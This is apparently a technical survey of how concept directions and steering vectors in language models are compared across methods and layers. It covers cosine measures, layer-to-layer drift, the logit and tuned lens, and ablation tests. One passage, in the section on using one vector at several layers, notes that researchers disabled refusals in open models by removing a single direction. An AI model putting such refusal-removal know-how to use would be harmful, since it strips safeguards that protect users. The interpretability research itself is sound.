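Centring makes the vectors add up to zero, which constrains the cosines between them. If n centred vectors have equal length, their average pairwise cosine must be −1/(n − 1). This is about −0.007 for Gangloff's 136 concepts, so an average near zero is a result of centring, not a finding about mathematics. With only two concepts, the centred vectors are exact opposites whatever the model represents. To compare two methods, a researcher should centre each method's vectors over the same large set of concepts, then compare the two vectors for a given concept.

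Taking the absolute value of the cosine makes sense for principal components, whose sign is arbitrary. For steering vectors, it discards meaningful information, since a cosine of −0.5 becomes 0.5 even though the two vectors may push the model in opposite ways. It also prevents positive and negative values from cancelling, so the average for random vectors stays above zero, at about 0.012 in 4,096 dimensions.

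Kocielnik and colleagues used absolute cosine values for their nine risk-taking directions and found that the order of averaging mattered even more. Computing the cosine at each layer and then averaging gave values that differed about eightfold from those they got by averaging each method's vectors over layers first. They attribute the difference to the directions rotating across layers, which leaves directions from distant layers nearly perpendicular, so that averaging them destroys the relationship.

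Rotation alone would not have that effect. Suppose two methods' vectors at each of eight layers share a part that rotates from layer to layer, and each vector also has a part specific to its method that stays fixed. If all these parts have the same length and are perpendicular to one another, the cosine at every layer is 0.5. Averaging the vectors across layers before computing the cosine shrinks the shared part but not the fixed parts, so the cosine falls to 0.11. If instead the shared part is fixed and the method-specific parts rotate, the cosine rises to 0.89. Averaging the vectors first therefore gives more weight to whatever persists across layers. Cosines that change sign between layers would widen the gap between the two measures further, because taking absolute values prevents cancellation only when the cosines are computed before averaging.

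Reporting only the average of within-layer cosines can also hide variation. Kocielnik and colleagues checked for this with a regression on 1,296 cosines. The families of the two directions being compared explained 60% of the variation, depth explained 4.5%, and the choice of model 0.6%. An average over layers was therefore a fair summary of which families agreed.

### Agreement in scores and effects

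For directions used as probes, a more direct measure is the correlation between their scores on new texts. With C as the covariance of the activations on those texts,

correlation = uᵀCv / √(uᵀCu × vᵀCv)

The correlation between two directions' scores does not depend on the coordinates, provided that when the coordinates change, both directions are converted so that they still give each text the same score. In the worked example, the scores from the discriminant and the mean difference have a correlation of 0.81, even though the cosine between the two directions is 0.47. Part of that correlation arises because any two working detectors score texts with the concept higher than texts without it. Among texts of one class, the correlation is 0.75.

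Two methods' scores can also agree for reasons that have little to do with the model's understanding. Simple word counts separated the texts about Gangloff's mathematical concepts with an AUROC of 0.98, better than the concept vectors did, so two methods that only pick up vocabulary would have highly correlated scores. Gangloff dealt with a similar problem by removing the part of the model's results that word counts could predict and analysing what was left.

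The natural way to compare steering vectors is by how they change the output. A researcher can steer the same texts with each vector, record the change in every token's score, and compute the cosine between the two lists of changes. The perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) from an earlier example would score 1, because they had the same effect. But the result depends on the texts, the steering strength, and which outcomes the researcher records.

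The typical size of an effect also varies between models. In Kocielnik and colleagues' card game, the spread of steering effects was 9.8 times as large in Qwen as in Ministral. Dividing each model's spread by its spread for random directions reduced the ratio to 1.9. But on the questionnaire about risky activities, the same correction increased the difference between models from a ratio of 4.2 to 5.7. The correction helps compare models only if the models most affected by random directions are also the ones most affected by other vectors.

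A small cosine can predict an effect accurately when it compares a scoring rule, such as a gradient, with a displacement, such as a mean-difference vector. Gangloff computed a "writing vector" for each concept, the gradient that most raises the score of the concept's name, and compared it with the concept's mean-difference vector. The cosines averaged 0.06 and 0.09 for emotions in two models, and about 0.02 or less for most mathematical concepts, where chance was about 0.015. Steering with an emotion's vector put the emotion's name among the 20 to 60 tokens whose probability rose most. For technical mathematical concepts, the name's typical rank was between 1,500 and 29,000. Across 48 mathematical concepts, larger cosines went with better ranks (rank correlations of −0.75 and −0.85 in the two models). This makes sense because the product of a gradient and a displacement is the predicted change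 in the output, and that product does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

Effects should be measured without using the vectors being tested. When Gangloff steered with a concept vector and then scored the resulting text on the same vector, the score rose by 0.21 standard deviations, but a second language model detected no increase in the concept. Inserting one real sentence about the concept raised the score by only 0.15, and the second model detected the change.

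### What a report of agreement should state

Yao and colleagues ask researchers to specify what kind of object they are comparing, how they computed it, where in the model they read it, and what they claim about it. For two concept directions, a useful report would include:

- the model, layer and token position, and the texts behind each direction
- whether each direction is a scoring rule or a displacement, and how the researcher converted one into the other
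- the inner product, and any centring or whitening before the comparison
- the signed cosine at each layer, with the order of averaging if the report also gives a summary
- each method's split-half agreement, and the cosines between directions for different concepts
- the correlation of scores on new texts if the directions are for detection, or the similarity of their effects at matched strengths if they are for steering
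- the length of each steering vector, because the same multiplier produces a different push when the lengths differ

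## How a concept's direction changes from layer to layer, and why

The same method, applied to the same texts, can produce almost perpendicular directions at layers 10 and 20 of a language model. Four studies have measured this change, and the cosine between directions ranges from about 0.9 for neighbouring layers to almost zero for layers eight apart. The studies disagree on the cause.

### Four sets of measurements

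Fabien Roger found that gender directions from different layers of GPT-J could have low cosine similarity, whichever method he used. The similarity fell below 0.5 across 15 layers. His impression was that the direction changes continuously through the network.

A continuous change could follow two patterns. If the direction turned within a single plane, the angles would add up, and 4 degrees per layer would give 60 degrees (a cosine of 0.5) after 15 layers. If each layer turned the direction toward a new dimension, the cosines would multiply, and reaching 0.5 in 15 layers would take 17 degrees per layer. The results of the other studies fit the second pattern much better.

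Kocielnik and colleagues compared nine risk-taking directions in four models and measured the absolute cosine between each direction and its own version at other layers. It was about 0.5 at a distance of two layers and close to the chance level at eight. If the cosine halved every two layers, it would be about 0.06 at eight. One direction, however, still had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 at a distance of 14 to 16 layers.

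The change was slower for the mathematical concepts that Gangloff studied in four models. Directions in neighbouring layers had cosines of 0.88 to 0.90, and the similarity decayed over about 10 or 11 layers. In all four models, the layers formed three blocks based on these cosines, with boundaries at about 25% and 70% of the depth. The directions kept turning well past the first quarter of the network, even though the concepts were about equally easy to detect from there to the second-to-last layer, with an AUROC that varied by at most 0.05 between layers.

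*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) has the largest set of measurements, covering 17 concepts in 29 models, or 493 combinations. For each combination, Henry used about 250 contrast pairs to compute the mean difference and a separation score at every layer. The separation score is the distance between the class averages relative to the spread within the classes, and it usually rises and falls more than once from the first layer to the last. Henry divided the network at the low points between peaks and treated each region as a stretch of layers in which the model forms the concept.

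The absolute cosine between the directions at the start and end of a region averaged 0.285. It was below 0.5 in 91.5% of combinations and below 0.1 in 15.4%. Model averages ranged from 0.10 in GPT-2 to 0.49 in Qwen2.5-3B.

Henry also computed split-half agreement in seven of the models, at the layer with the highest separation score. It averaged 0.970, so directions at that layer were far more repeatable than one would expect from the start-to-end cosine. Agreement was only 0.760 for the small model Gemma-2-2b. Henry reports fitting the noise formula that Varshney tested, 1/(1 + s/n), with s ≈ 49 for this model and 3.3 for a GPT-2 model. The Gemma model would therefore need about 15 times as many pairs for an equally stable direction.

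### Why the figures differ

Henry's 0.285 and Gangloff's 0.88 to 0.90 are easier to reconcile than they look, because they cover different distances. Henry's regions together cover the whole network, with an average of 2.21 regions per combination. The 23 models whose depths Henry lists average 29 layers, so a typical region has about 13. If the cosine between neighbouring layers is 0.89, multiplying it across layers gives 0.285 after about 11 layers.

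The direction probably turns less evenly across layers than this calculation assumes. In Henry's data, the cosine between neighbouring layers' directions averaged 0.62 at the largest change, which corresponds to an angle of 52 degrees.

Henry's average also depends on how many regions the procedure divides the network into. Regions with more layers had lower start-to-end cosines (a correlation of −0.53), so dividing the same network into more regions would make the concepts appear to turn less. The average also rises from 0.285 to 0.342 if every region gets equal weight, instead of every combination of concept and model.

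Kocielnik and colleagues' directions changed much faster across layers than Gangloff's, even over the same distance. Their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.5 when two layers apart, while Gangloff's results for neighbouring layers imply about 0.8 at that distance. The number of layers in the models doesn't explain the difference either, because both studies include 7-billion-parameter Qwen models with the same 28-layer design.

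The choice of token may matter more. Most of Kocielnik and colleagues' methods use the last token of a prompt, just before the model answers. Their exceptional direction came from activations averaged over the model's own responses. An average over many tokens may preserve what stays constant through a text, while the last token before an answer reflects rapidly changing preparations for it. But the exceptional method also used different texts, so testing this explanation would require computing one concept's direction both ways from the same responses. Token position can't be the whole explanation, because Gangloff also used last tokens, at the end of passages about mathematics.

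Sampling noise can also raise the cosines between layers, because directions computed from the same texts share errors. In Gangloff's middle layers, split-half agreement was only about 0.70, which corresponds to 0.82 for the full set of texts. If the errors at neighbouring layers had been independent, the cosine between their directions would have averaged at most about 0.82. It was 0.88 to 0.90, so the layers must have shared much of their error.

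Noise may still account for part of Henry's result, because the split-half agreement of 0.970 is for the layer with the best separation. Henry acknowledges that directions at the start of a region are noisier and that their split-half agreement was not measured. But for noise alone to lower the cosine to 0.285, the agreement at the starting layer would have to be only about 0.04, assuming independent errors.

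Such a low value is unlikely in general but possible at the very beginning of a network. Of Henry's 1,091 regions, 493 start at the first layer. Gangloff found that the embedding of a text's last token carried no usable information about the concept (AUROC 0.49 to 0.50), and that one layer of processing raised the AUROC only to 0.65 to 0.67. Some of Henry's starting directions may therefore contain little more than noise. Measuring split-half agreement at the starting layers would show how many, and Henry notes that the stored directions are enough for this.

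### How adding to a vector turns it

The way a transformer works gives a reason to expect concept directions to change. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The mean difference at layer L is therefore exactly

Δμ(L) = Δμ(embedding) + Δ(output of layer 1) + … + Δ(output of layer L)

where each Δ is the mean difference in that one term. If the paired texts end in the same token, as Roger's did, the embedding term is zero at that token, and the whole mean difference comes from the layers.

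Suppose the next layer adds a part that is perpendicular to the current mean difference and half as long. If the current length is 1, the new length is √(1 + 0.25) = 1.118, and the cosine between the old and new vectors is 1/1.118 = 0.89. If every layer adds a part of this relative length, perpendicular to everything before it, the cosine after n layers is

cosine = 1 / 1.118ⁿ

This gives a cosine of 0.64 after four layers and 0.33 after ten. Gangloff's directions had cosines of 0.58 to 0.79 when they were four layers apart, so the calculation matches the measured drift quite well, even though it assumes that no layer removes anything from the residual stream.

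The calculation also predicts that the mean difference grows by 12% per layer, or about threefold in ten layers. To produce the faster drift that Kocielnik and colleagues measured, each layer would have to add a perpendicular part as long as the current vector, and the length would grow 16-fold in eight layers. That seems too much, so the layers in their models probably also cancel some of what earlier layers wrote. With cancellation, a vector can turn without growing. For a cosine of 0.89 at constant length, a layer has to cancel 11% of the old vector and add a perpendicular part 45% as long as the old vector. The vectors' lengths would help to show whether layers only add or also cancel, but researchers often scale directions to length 1 before comparing them.

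A concept's directions at two layers can be 71 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.33) either because the concept has moved or because it has spread to new dimensions while remaining in the old ones. If layers only add perpendicular parts, the residual stream still contains all of the original mean difference. After ten layers, the vector is 3.05 times as long and has a cosine of 0.33 with the original, so its component along the original direction is 3.05 × 0.33 ≈ 1, the same as before. If the vector instead turns at constant length, that component falls to 0.33.

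Probe directions can also change because the noise changes, even when the mean difference stays the same. In the two-number example, the mean difference is (4, 1), the variances are 16 and 1, and the discriminant points along (0.25, 1). Suppose the next layer adds noise with a variance of 15 to the second coordinate, unrelated to the concept. Both variances are now 16, so the discriminant points along (4, 1), a turn of 62 degrees, although the layer added no information about the concept. Studies of how a concept moves through a network should therefore not mix probe directions with mean differences.

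### Concept formation or a change of coordinates

The additive calculation shows how a direction can turn, but it doesn't explain why layers add perpendicular parts. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) describes concepts as forming over many layers, with each layer building on the output of earlier ones. On this account, the direction turns because the model is still assembling the concept, and it settles once the concept is complete.

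A concept's direction may instead change because the layers gradually re-express everything in new coordinates, including content unrelated to the concept. All directions would then turn together, so we could learn little about when a concept forms from how its direction turns.

This alternative can hold even if each layer only adds to its input. Suppose a layer adds ½(−y, x) to every activation (x, y). A concept direction (1, 0) becomes (1, 0.5), and another, (0, 1), becomes (−0.5, 1). Each new direction has a cosine of 0.89 with the original, and the two are still perpendicular. The dispute is over whether what a layer adds follows one rule for all concepts, as in this example, or a different rule for each.

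Gangloff tested this with 20 pseudo-concepts, each built from 90 texts drawn at random from all the concepts' collections. The vector for a pseudo-concept is its texts' average activation minus the overall average, so it mostly captures chance differences between texts. These vectors drifted from layer to layer at the same rate as those for real concepts such as "group" or "ring". Gangloff concluded that the drift is a property of the residual stream and not of the concepts.

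Noise in the real concept vectors is unlikely to have hidden a difference in how fast real concepts and pseudo-concepts turn. Split-half agreement of 0.70 implies that roughly four fifths of a concept vector's squared length is signal, so if the signal had turned much faster than the noise, the difference would have been visible. But a random batch of texts still has content, which the model also processes layer by layer. The test is therefore evidence against turning specific to the chosen concept, but it does not show that the turning is unrelated to the processing of meaning in general.

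Gangloff also computed the similarities between all pairs of concepts at each layer. These sets of similarities had correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 across layers, far above the cosine between any one concept's directions at different layers. A shared change of coordinates would produce such high correlations, but for nearby layers they are weaker evidence of one than they seem. If each layer added to every concept's vector its own unrelated perpendicular part, half as long as the vector, the cosines between concepts would all shrink by about 20% per layer. Uniform shrinkage doesn't affect a correlation, so the correlation could stay high until the remaining similarities were too small to distinguish from chance.

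A third test avoids this problem. Gangloff fitted a linear map from one layer to another using 75% of the concepts, then used the map to predict the directions of the other 25%. The map could rotate the space spanned by the concept vectors but not stretch it. If each concept's direction rotated independently, a map fitted on some concepts would not help predict the others.

| Distance between layers | Cosine with the unchanged earlier direction | Cosine with the direction predicted by the map |
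|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87–0.96 | 0.94–0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58–0.79 | 0.79–0.91 |

The map did better than the unchanged direction in all four models. At a distance of four layers, it accounted for roughly half of the change, measured as the share of a direction's squared length that lies outside the earlier direction. The other half may be specific to individual concepts, or the map may have had too little data. It was fitted to no more than about 150 vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions, so it could not have learned how to turn the parts of a new concept that lay outside their span. Gangloff notes that sampling errors shared by the layers could also have improved the fit.

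Some of Henry's results suggest differences between concepts. Across the 17 concepts, those with lower start-to-end cosines had main regions that ended at greater depth (rank correlation −0.75). But longer regions tend both to end later and to have lower cosines. After adjusting for region length, the correlation was −0.54 (p = 0.03) with 23 models and −0.44 (p = 0.09) with all 29. The regions also cover different layers for different concepts, so even under a shared change of coordinates, the cosines could easily differ because some layers turn all directions more than others.

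### A control that would separate the two explanations

Henry's noise floor can't establish whether the formation of particular concepts explains the turning, because it doesn't show how far a direction with no concept in it would turn between two layers. A suitable control would apply Gangloff's idea to Henry's regions by swapping the labels "with the concept" and "without the concept" in a random half of the contrast pairs. The concept would then cancel on average, and the resulting mean difference would reflect only accidental differences between texts. If directions computed this way also had a start-to-end cosine of about 0.285 over the same layers, concept formation would not be needed to explain the turning. A much higher cosine would strongly support Henry's explanation.

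A second control would show how much of a concept's own turning is shared:

1. Fit a map from the starting layer to the final layer of a region, using many tokens of ordinary text and none of the concept's texts.
2. Compute the concept's direction at the starting layer from one half of the contrast pairs, and carry it forward with the map.
3. Compute the direction at the final layer from the other half, and compare it with the one the map predicts.
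4. Divide the cosine by the highest value that noise allows, given the split-half agreement at both layers.

A result close to 1 would be evidence for a general change of coordinates. A result well below 1 would mean that the concept changed in a way the map could not predict, for example because attention added new information about it from earlier tokens.

In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) ran an experiment close to this second control on small models trained for the study, with 12 layers and 768 dimensions. A single rotation, fitted to the activations of ordinary tokens and not to the concepts, mapped the whole set of concept directions from layer to layer with an R² of 0.93. The rotation came from an antisymmetric part of each layer's response, like the rule that added ½(−y, x) above. This strongly supports a shared change of coordinates, at least through the earlier layers of a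 small model.

In the last layers, where the model settles on its next word, the best rotation explained only 38% of the change in the activations, and 64% of the resulting content was perpendicular to anything a rotation could have produced. The activations also became 1.74 times as long, which a rotation can't cause. Oskin concluded that the model adds the answer as new content rather than rotating existing content into it.

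So the two explanations may apply at different depths. In Oskin's models, the final prediction became the top one at layer 9.2 of 12 on average, about three quarters of the way through. Gangloff's last block of similar layers begins at about 70% of the depth. The two studies used very different models and measured different things, so the match could be a coincidence, but both results would also fit if concept directions first turn together and the later layers then write the answer. For most of the network, the evidence now favours a general change of coordinates. The controls above would test whether that also holds for Henry's larger set of concepts and models.

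### The layer where the turning is supposed to stop

If a direction turns while its concept forms and then settles, the best place to compute it should be just after it settles. Henry calls the first layer after a region the handoff layer. Henry compared ablating the region's final direction at this layer with ablating the direction at the layer of peak separation inside the region. For concepts with several regions, Henry ablated at one layer in each. Henry then measured how much separation between texts with and without the concept remained at the end of the network.

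Ablating at the handoff layer removed more separation than ablating at the peak layer in 341 of the 493 combinations (69%). But the handoff layer nearly always comes after the peak, and a later ablation has an advantage because it leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept.

Henry therefore ran a control that matched each handoff layer with another layer at a similar depth, chosen without regard to where the region ended. The handoff layers outperformed the matched layers in only 263 combinations (53%), no better than chance. In an earlier version of the control, the handoff layers did better 94.5% of the time, but that version compared ablations at an average of 2.57 layers with an ablation at a single, usually shallower layer. Henry withdrew the claim that the handoff layer is an especially good place to intervene.

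The corrected control is also limited, because the last region always ends at the network's final layer and leaves no later layer to match with it. In 453 of the combinations, Henry had to take at least one control layer from inside a region. In the other 40, the handoff layers did better than the control layers 16 times, but 17 of those 40 combinations came from one model with incomplete data.

It is also doubtful that the direction settles at the handoff layer. The procedure uses the separation score, not how fast the direction is turning, to find where a region ends. In the 598 regions that end before the final layer, the cosine between the region's last direction and the direction one layer later averaged 0.83, an angle of 34 degrees. Neighbouring layers in Gangloff's models, with no boundary between them, had higher cosines. Henry did not measure whether the supposedly settled direction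 lasts until the output.

### Reading the middle layers with output vectors

Changes in a concept's direction between layers limit the logit lens, a once common method for inspecting a model that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The method applies the model's output matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the network ended there, and lists the words the model would predict at that point. It works well if the model refines its prediction along fixed directions, so that the vector for "she" minus the vector for "he" represents gender in every layer.

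Roger found that in GPT-J, patching or ablation along the difference between the output vectors for "she" and "he" worked on simple gender tests at the last layer but failed in the middle of the network. He concluded that much of the model's processing happens in directions perpendicular to that difference.

The tuned lens (Belrose et al., 2023) is meant to correct for this by training a separate translator for each layer. The translator multiplies the layer's activations by a matrix and adds a constant vector, which puts them in a form the output matrix can use. It can therefore account for a change of coordinates that all tokens share. But the tuned lens still expresses everything as predicted words, and Henry points out that concepts such as credibility have no single word. A lens also can't show how the model arrived at an answer because, as Oskin notes, the same activation gives the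 same reading whether the model turned old content into the answer or added the answer separately.

Something besides a change of coordinates probably contributes to the poor match between output vectors and concepts in the middle layers. Gangloff's writing vectors account for such a change, because they are the output vectors for the concepts' names, translated back to earlier layers. When a name had several tokens, Gangloff used only the first. Gangloff tested whether a concept's mean-difference vector was closer to that concept's writing vector than to those of 11 other concepts. The table gives the share of successes in a 64-layer model; chance would give 0.08.

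| Concepts | Layer 20 | Layer 40 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Mathematical concepts named by a common word, such as "ring" | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| Other mathematical concepts | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The match improved a lot between layers 40 and 60, which suggests that the later layers add information about the particular word, as they did in Oskin's small models. If the middle-layer vectors had differed from the late ones only by a shared linear change of coordinates, this translation should have removed most of the difference, and the match would have been about equally good at every depth.

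Oskin proposes a reason why vectors don't point toward output words until then. Attention mixes vectors from different tokens, and mixing vectors that pointed toward output words would blur the predictions for neighbouring tokens. Oskin tested this by rotating vectors 10 degrees toward the output directions before attention mixed them. This harmed the model's predictions 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. When each token kept its own rotated vector, without mixing, the two rotations did almost equal harm, with a ratio of 1.05.

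These results make it less surprising that Nadaf could steer models toward answers that the output matrix did not recover from the middle layers. Failing to read a concept from a layer with output vectors is not evidence that the layer lacks it.

### Using one vector at several layers

Researchers sometimes compute a direction at one layer and apply it at others. How well this works depends on what they use the direction for and why it changes between layers.

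A direction found at one layer may still detect the concept at later layers, even if it has a low cosine with the directions found there. If later layers only add components perpendicular to the concept's old direction, texts with and without the concept stay just as far apart along it, though those layers may also add noise along it. If the layers rotate the whole space, that distance shrinks. A researcher can check whether the old direction still works by testing the original probe at each later layer before training a new one, adjusting the threshold if the average score has shifted.

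Ablation is more sensitive to differences in direction between layers. Ablating with a direction taken from the neighbouring layer, which has a cosine of 0.89 with the current layer's mean difference, leaves 45% of the distance between the class averages. Using a direction from ten layers away, with a cosine of 0.33, leaves 94%.

Even so, removing one direction at every layer can work. Henry cites Andy Arditi and colleagues, who disabled refusals in 13 open models by removing a single direction throughout the network. This probably works because they also remove the direction at the layers where it fits the concept well. If that removes the concept there, later layers have little of it left to rotate or build on.

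If a shared change of coordinates occurs between layers 10 and 20, it also rotates a steering vector added at layer 10, so by layer 20 the vector points roughly in the concept's direction there. Adding the original layer 10 vector again at layer 20 would push the activation in a different direction. To steer at both layers, a researcher should compute a new vector at layer 20 or convert the old one using the same rule as for moving a steering vector between models.

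Henry mentions a pilot experiment on sentiment in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that fits this reasoning. In the early and middle regions, a single direction worked better for steering at one point. In the deepest region, a single direction had almost no effect, while separate directions for each layer had the strongest effect of the experiment. The pilot covered only one concept in one model, and nobody independently checked whether the text stayed coherent at the highest strength.

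## Whether agreement with other methods marks a better direction

It makes sense to trust the direction closest to those found by other methods if all the methods estimate the same direction, each with its own errors, because the closest one will then tend to have the smallest error. If the methods estimate different things, the value of agreement depends on what the direction is for and which other directions it is compared with.

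### Four kinds of quality

A direction can be good in at least four ways:

- **Detection:** its scores separate new texts with the concept from new texts without it.
- **Steering:** adding it changes the concept in the output a lot for a given side effect, such as a given change in the model's predictions on neutral text.
- **Patching or removal:** swapping the component along it carries the concept from one text to another, or ablating it leaves little for a newly trained classifier to find.
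- **Freedom from unrelated content:** it does not respond to things like length or topic when these vary independently of the concept.

In the two-number example, where the mean difference is (4, 1) and the variances are 16 and 1, a direction that is better for detecting the concept can be worse for removing it. The table shows the family w(λ), from the discriminant (λ = 0) to the mean difference (λ = ∞).

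| λ | Cosine to the discriminant | Cosine to the mean difference | Detection (AUROC) | Distance between class averages left after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 88% |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 77% |
| 8.5 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 32% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.78 | 3% |
| ∞ | 0.47 | 1 | 0.77 | 0% |

Of the five directions, those that agree more with the discriminant are better for detecting the concept and worse for removing it. The pattern reverses when the mean difference is the reference, so a study could report either link depending on which reference it used.

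Averaging over several methods still involves a choice of reference, because the average depends partly on how many methods of each type the researcher includes. Suppose the panel consists of the mean difference, DensRay, the first principal component, k-means and the discriminant. The mean difference then has an average cosine of 0.86 with the others, and the discriminant only 0.38. If we replace the principal component and k-means with the family members at λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, the mean difference's average falls to 0.65 and the discriminant's rises to 0.73. The discriminant is now the more typical direction, even though neither direction has changed.

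### Tests that share a method's objective

Agreement with some reference directions is bound to track quality, because the reference was itself optimized for the test used to measure quality. This was true of CDE's direction in Fabien Roger's patching test at layer 7 of GPT-J. A fairer comparison would use a reference from a method that optimizes for something other than the test.

The same problem can arise without a reference direction, when a method and its test use the same score. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, published as *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*, compared the mean difference for gender with a weighted version. They asked eight models to name the gender in a sentence, and computed

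s = probability of female words − probability of male words

The researchers put prompts with s above 0.05 in the female group and those below −0.05 in the male group, and averaged the activations from the rest to get a neutral average. For the weighted version, they subtracted the neutral average from each activation and weighted the result by the size of s. They then scaled each group's weighted average to length 1 and subtracted the male one from the female one.

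For both vectors, the correlation between s and the projections of new prompts onto the vector rose toward the later layers. It was higher for the weighted vector in six models and about the same in the other two. The table gives results for each vector at the layer where its projections predicted the sign of s with the smallest error. The last two columns show the typical size of s after ablation at that layer; lower is better.

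| Model | Layer, plain / weighted | Correlation with s, plain / weighted | Size of s before ablation | After, plain | After, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 29 / 37 | 0.81 / 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26 / 25 | 0.84 / 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Ministral-8B | 30 / 27 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 35 / 37 | 0.89 / 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
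| Qwen-1.8B | 19 / 19 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-7B | 26 / 29 | 0.69 / 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 37 / 37 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 29 / 27 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

The weighted vector's higher correlation with s follows partly from its formula. The unit vector whose projections have the largest covariance with s is proportional to the sum of (s − average s) × (h − average h) over the prompts, and the weighted vector is close to this sum. Testing on new prompts rules out overfitting to the old ones, but the test still measures correlation with s, which the method also uses to build the vector.

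The choice of layer may also explain some of the gap after ablation. The results were equal or nearly equal in Qwen-1.8B and Granite, the two models where both vectors came from the same layer. The larger gaps were all in models where the layers differed.

The weighted vector is often better at reducing s, which was Cyberey and colleagues' goal. Showing that it is also closer to the model's representation of gender would require comparing the two vectors on a test that doesn't use s. One possible test is filling in a missing pronoun in sentences about people at work, a task on which Cyberey and colleagues tried the weighted vector.

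### A standard from outside the model

In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) validated a gender direction without comparing it to directions from other methods. They applied Bolukbasi and colleagues' method to nine word pairs, averaging each word's activations over 6,000 Wikipedia contexts. The first principal component explained 32% to 42% of the variance in four models. In one of those models, they also tested random word pairs, for which it explained 18%.

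They then tested the gender direction on 470 first names they had not used to find it. One logistic regression predicted a name's usual gender from its whole activation, and another used only the activation's projection onto the gender direction.

| Model | Whole activation | Projection onto the gender direction | Projection onto a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.5% | 75.2% | 47.1% |
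| Mistral-7B | 74.0% | 67.8% | 55.2% |
| OLMo-7B | 76.6% | 80.6% | 56.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.7% | 70.6% | 55.6% |

This is good evidence that the direction detects gender in new words, but weaker evidence that it captures all the gender information in the activations. A projection can't contain more information than the activation it comes from, so the projection's higher accuracy in OLMo and Phi means that the classifier trained on the whole activation was overfitting. That classifier had thousands of coordinates and only about 330 training names, so its accuracy is easy to match.

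A second check used US records of the share of people with each name who are female. In Llama, this share had a correlation of 0.65 with the projection, but 0.87 with the probability the model gave to "female" when asked about the name. In Mistral, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.91. The models evidently have more information about the gender of names than the projection captures, although they may compute some of it only when asked.

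Directions that detected a concept well also did not always explain the models' behaviour well. An and colleagues had the models guess people's occupations from biographies, changing only the first name. For each of 28 occupations, they measured how strongly feminine names raised the share of correct guesses, and how strongly a name's projection onto the direction tracked the probability of the right occupation. Across occupations, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral. For nurses in Llama, however, the first measure was 0.66 and the second only 0.12, so the direction accounted for little of a strong bias.

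### When the best detector agrees least

*Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* (2023) provides the clearest evidence against using agreement as a general sign of quality. It compared six methods on three tasks in Llama-2-7b-chat. Each pair in the dataset describes two situations, one more pleasant than the other, such as forgetting to wear a mask at a pet store and forgetting to wear one at a nursing home. The methods used half of the roughly 13,700 training pairs and were tested on about 4,800 pairs.

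Logistic regression was the most accurate detector, at about 83%, even though its direction at layer 15 had a low cosine similarity with every other direction. The other directions were close to one another. Subtracting the activation for "Hate" from the one for "Love", which uses no training pairs, still gave an accuracy of about 78%.

The accuracy of random directions, about 60%, is a better baseline than 50%. The researchers chose the sign of every direction so that it pointed toward higher utility. Without that step, random directions would average 50%, because reversing a direction with 60% accuracy gives one with 40%.

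Agreement was a better guide for steering. The researchers added each direction while the model continued 500 texts, then used a separate classifier to check whether the results were more positive when steered in the positive direction than in the negative one. Most directions worked, but those from logistic regression did clearly worse than the rest in later layers. Differences in side effects are a less likely explanation for this gap, because all the vectors at a given layer had the same length and steering hardly changed the text's fluency except at the first layer. However, fluency is a coarse measure of side effects.

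The researchers suggest that logistic regression relied on features that happened to correlate with utility in this dataset but didn't affect the later layers. The method could also have been cancelling noise, and the detection and steering results fit both explanations.

The removal test gave a third pattern of results. After ablating each direction, the researchers trained a new classifier on the other half of the training pairs to see how much of the concept remained. Only the mean difference and the first principal component of the pair differences removed much of it, and the mean difference did about as well as LEACE. Ablating the logistic regression direction or the "Love" minus "Hate" direction had no visible effect, even though "Love" minus "Hate" was close to the directions from most other methods.

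Ablating the mean difference works largely because it makes the class averages equal, and a theorem shows that a linear classifier then can't detect the concept. The failures of nearby directions are more informative, and geometry can explain them. Ablating a direction with a cosine of 0.95 to the mean difference still leaves 31% of the distance between the class averages, and at 0.99 it leaves 14%. With thousands of training pairs, a new classifier can exploit a gap of that size. A direction may therefore be close enough to the mean difference for steering but much too far from it for removing the concept.

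Even after removal with the mean difference or LEACE, the new classifier's accuracy was somewhat above 50%. It fell to chance only when the classifier trained on the same pairs the removal method had used. Ablation had equalised the averages in one half of the data, but those in the other half were slightly different.

In this dataset, the direction that agreed least with the others was the best for detection, the worst for steering in later layers and one of the worst for removal. These results cover one concept in one model, and the apparent link with agreement depends heavily on a single outlier.

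### Agreement between examples

Agreement between contrast pairs, rather than between methods, does seem to predict good steering. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis, Joschka Braun steered Llama 2-7B-Chat toward behaviours from 36 multiple-choice datasets. Steering was more reliable, working on more of the individual questions, when the activation differences from single contrast pairs pointed the same way. It was also more reliable when the two classes were better separated along the steering vector.

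This is agreement within the data, not between methods. Suppose each pair's difference is the true mean difference plus an unrelated perpendicular part k times as long. Two pairs' differences then have a cosine of about

1 / (1 + k²)

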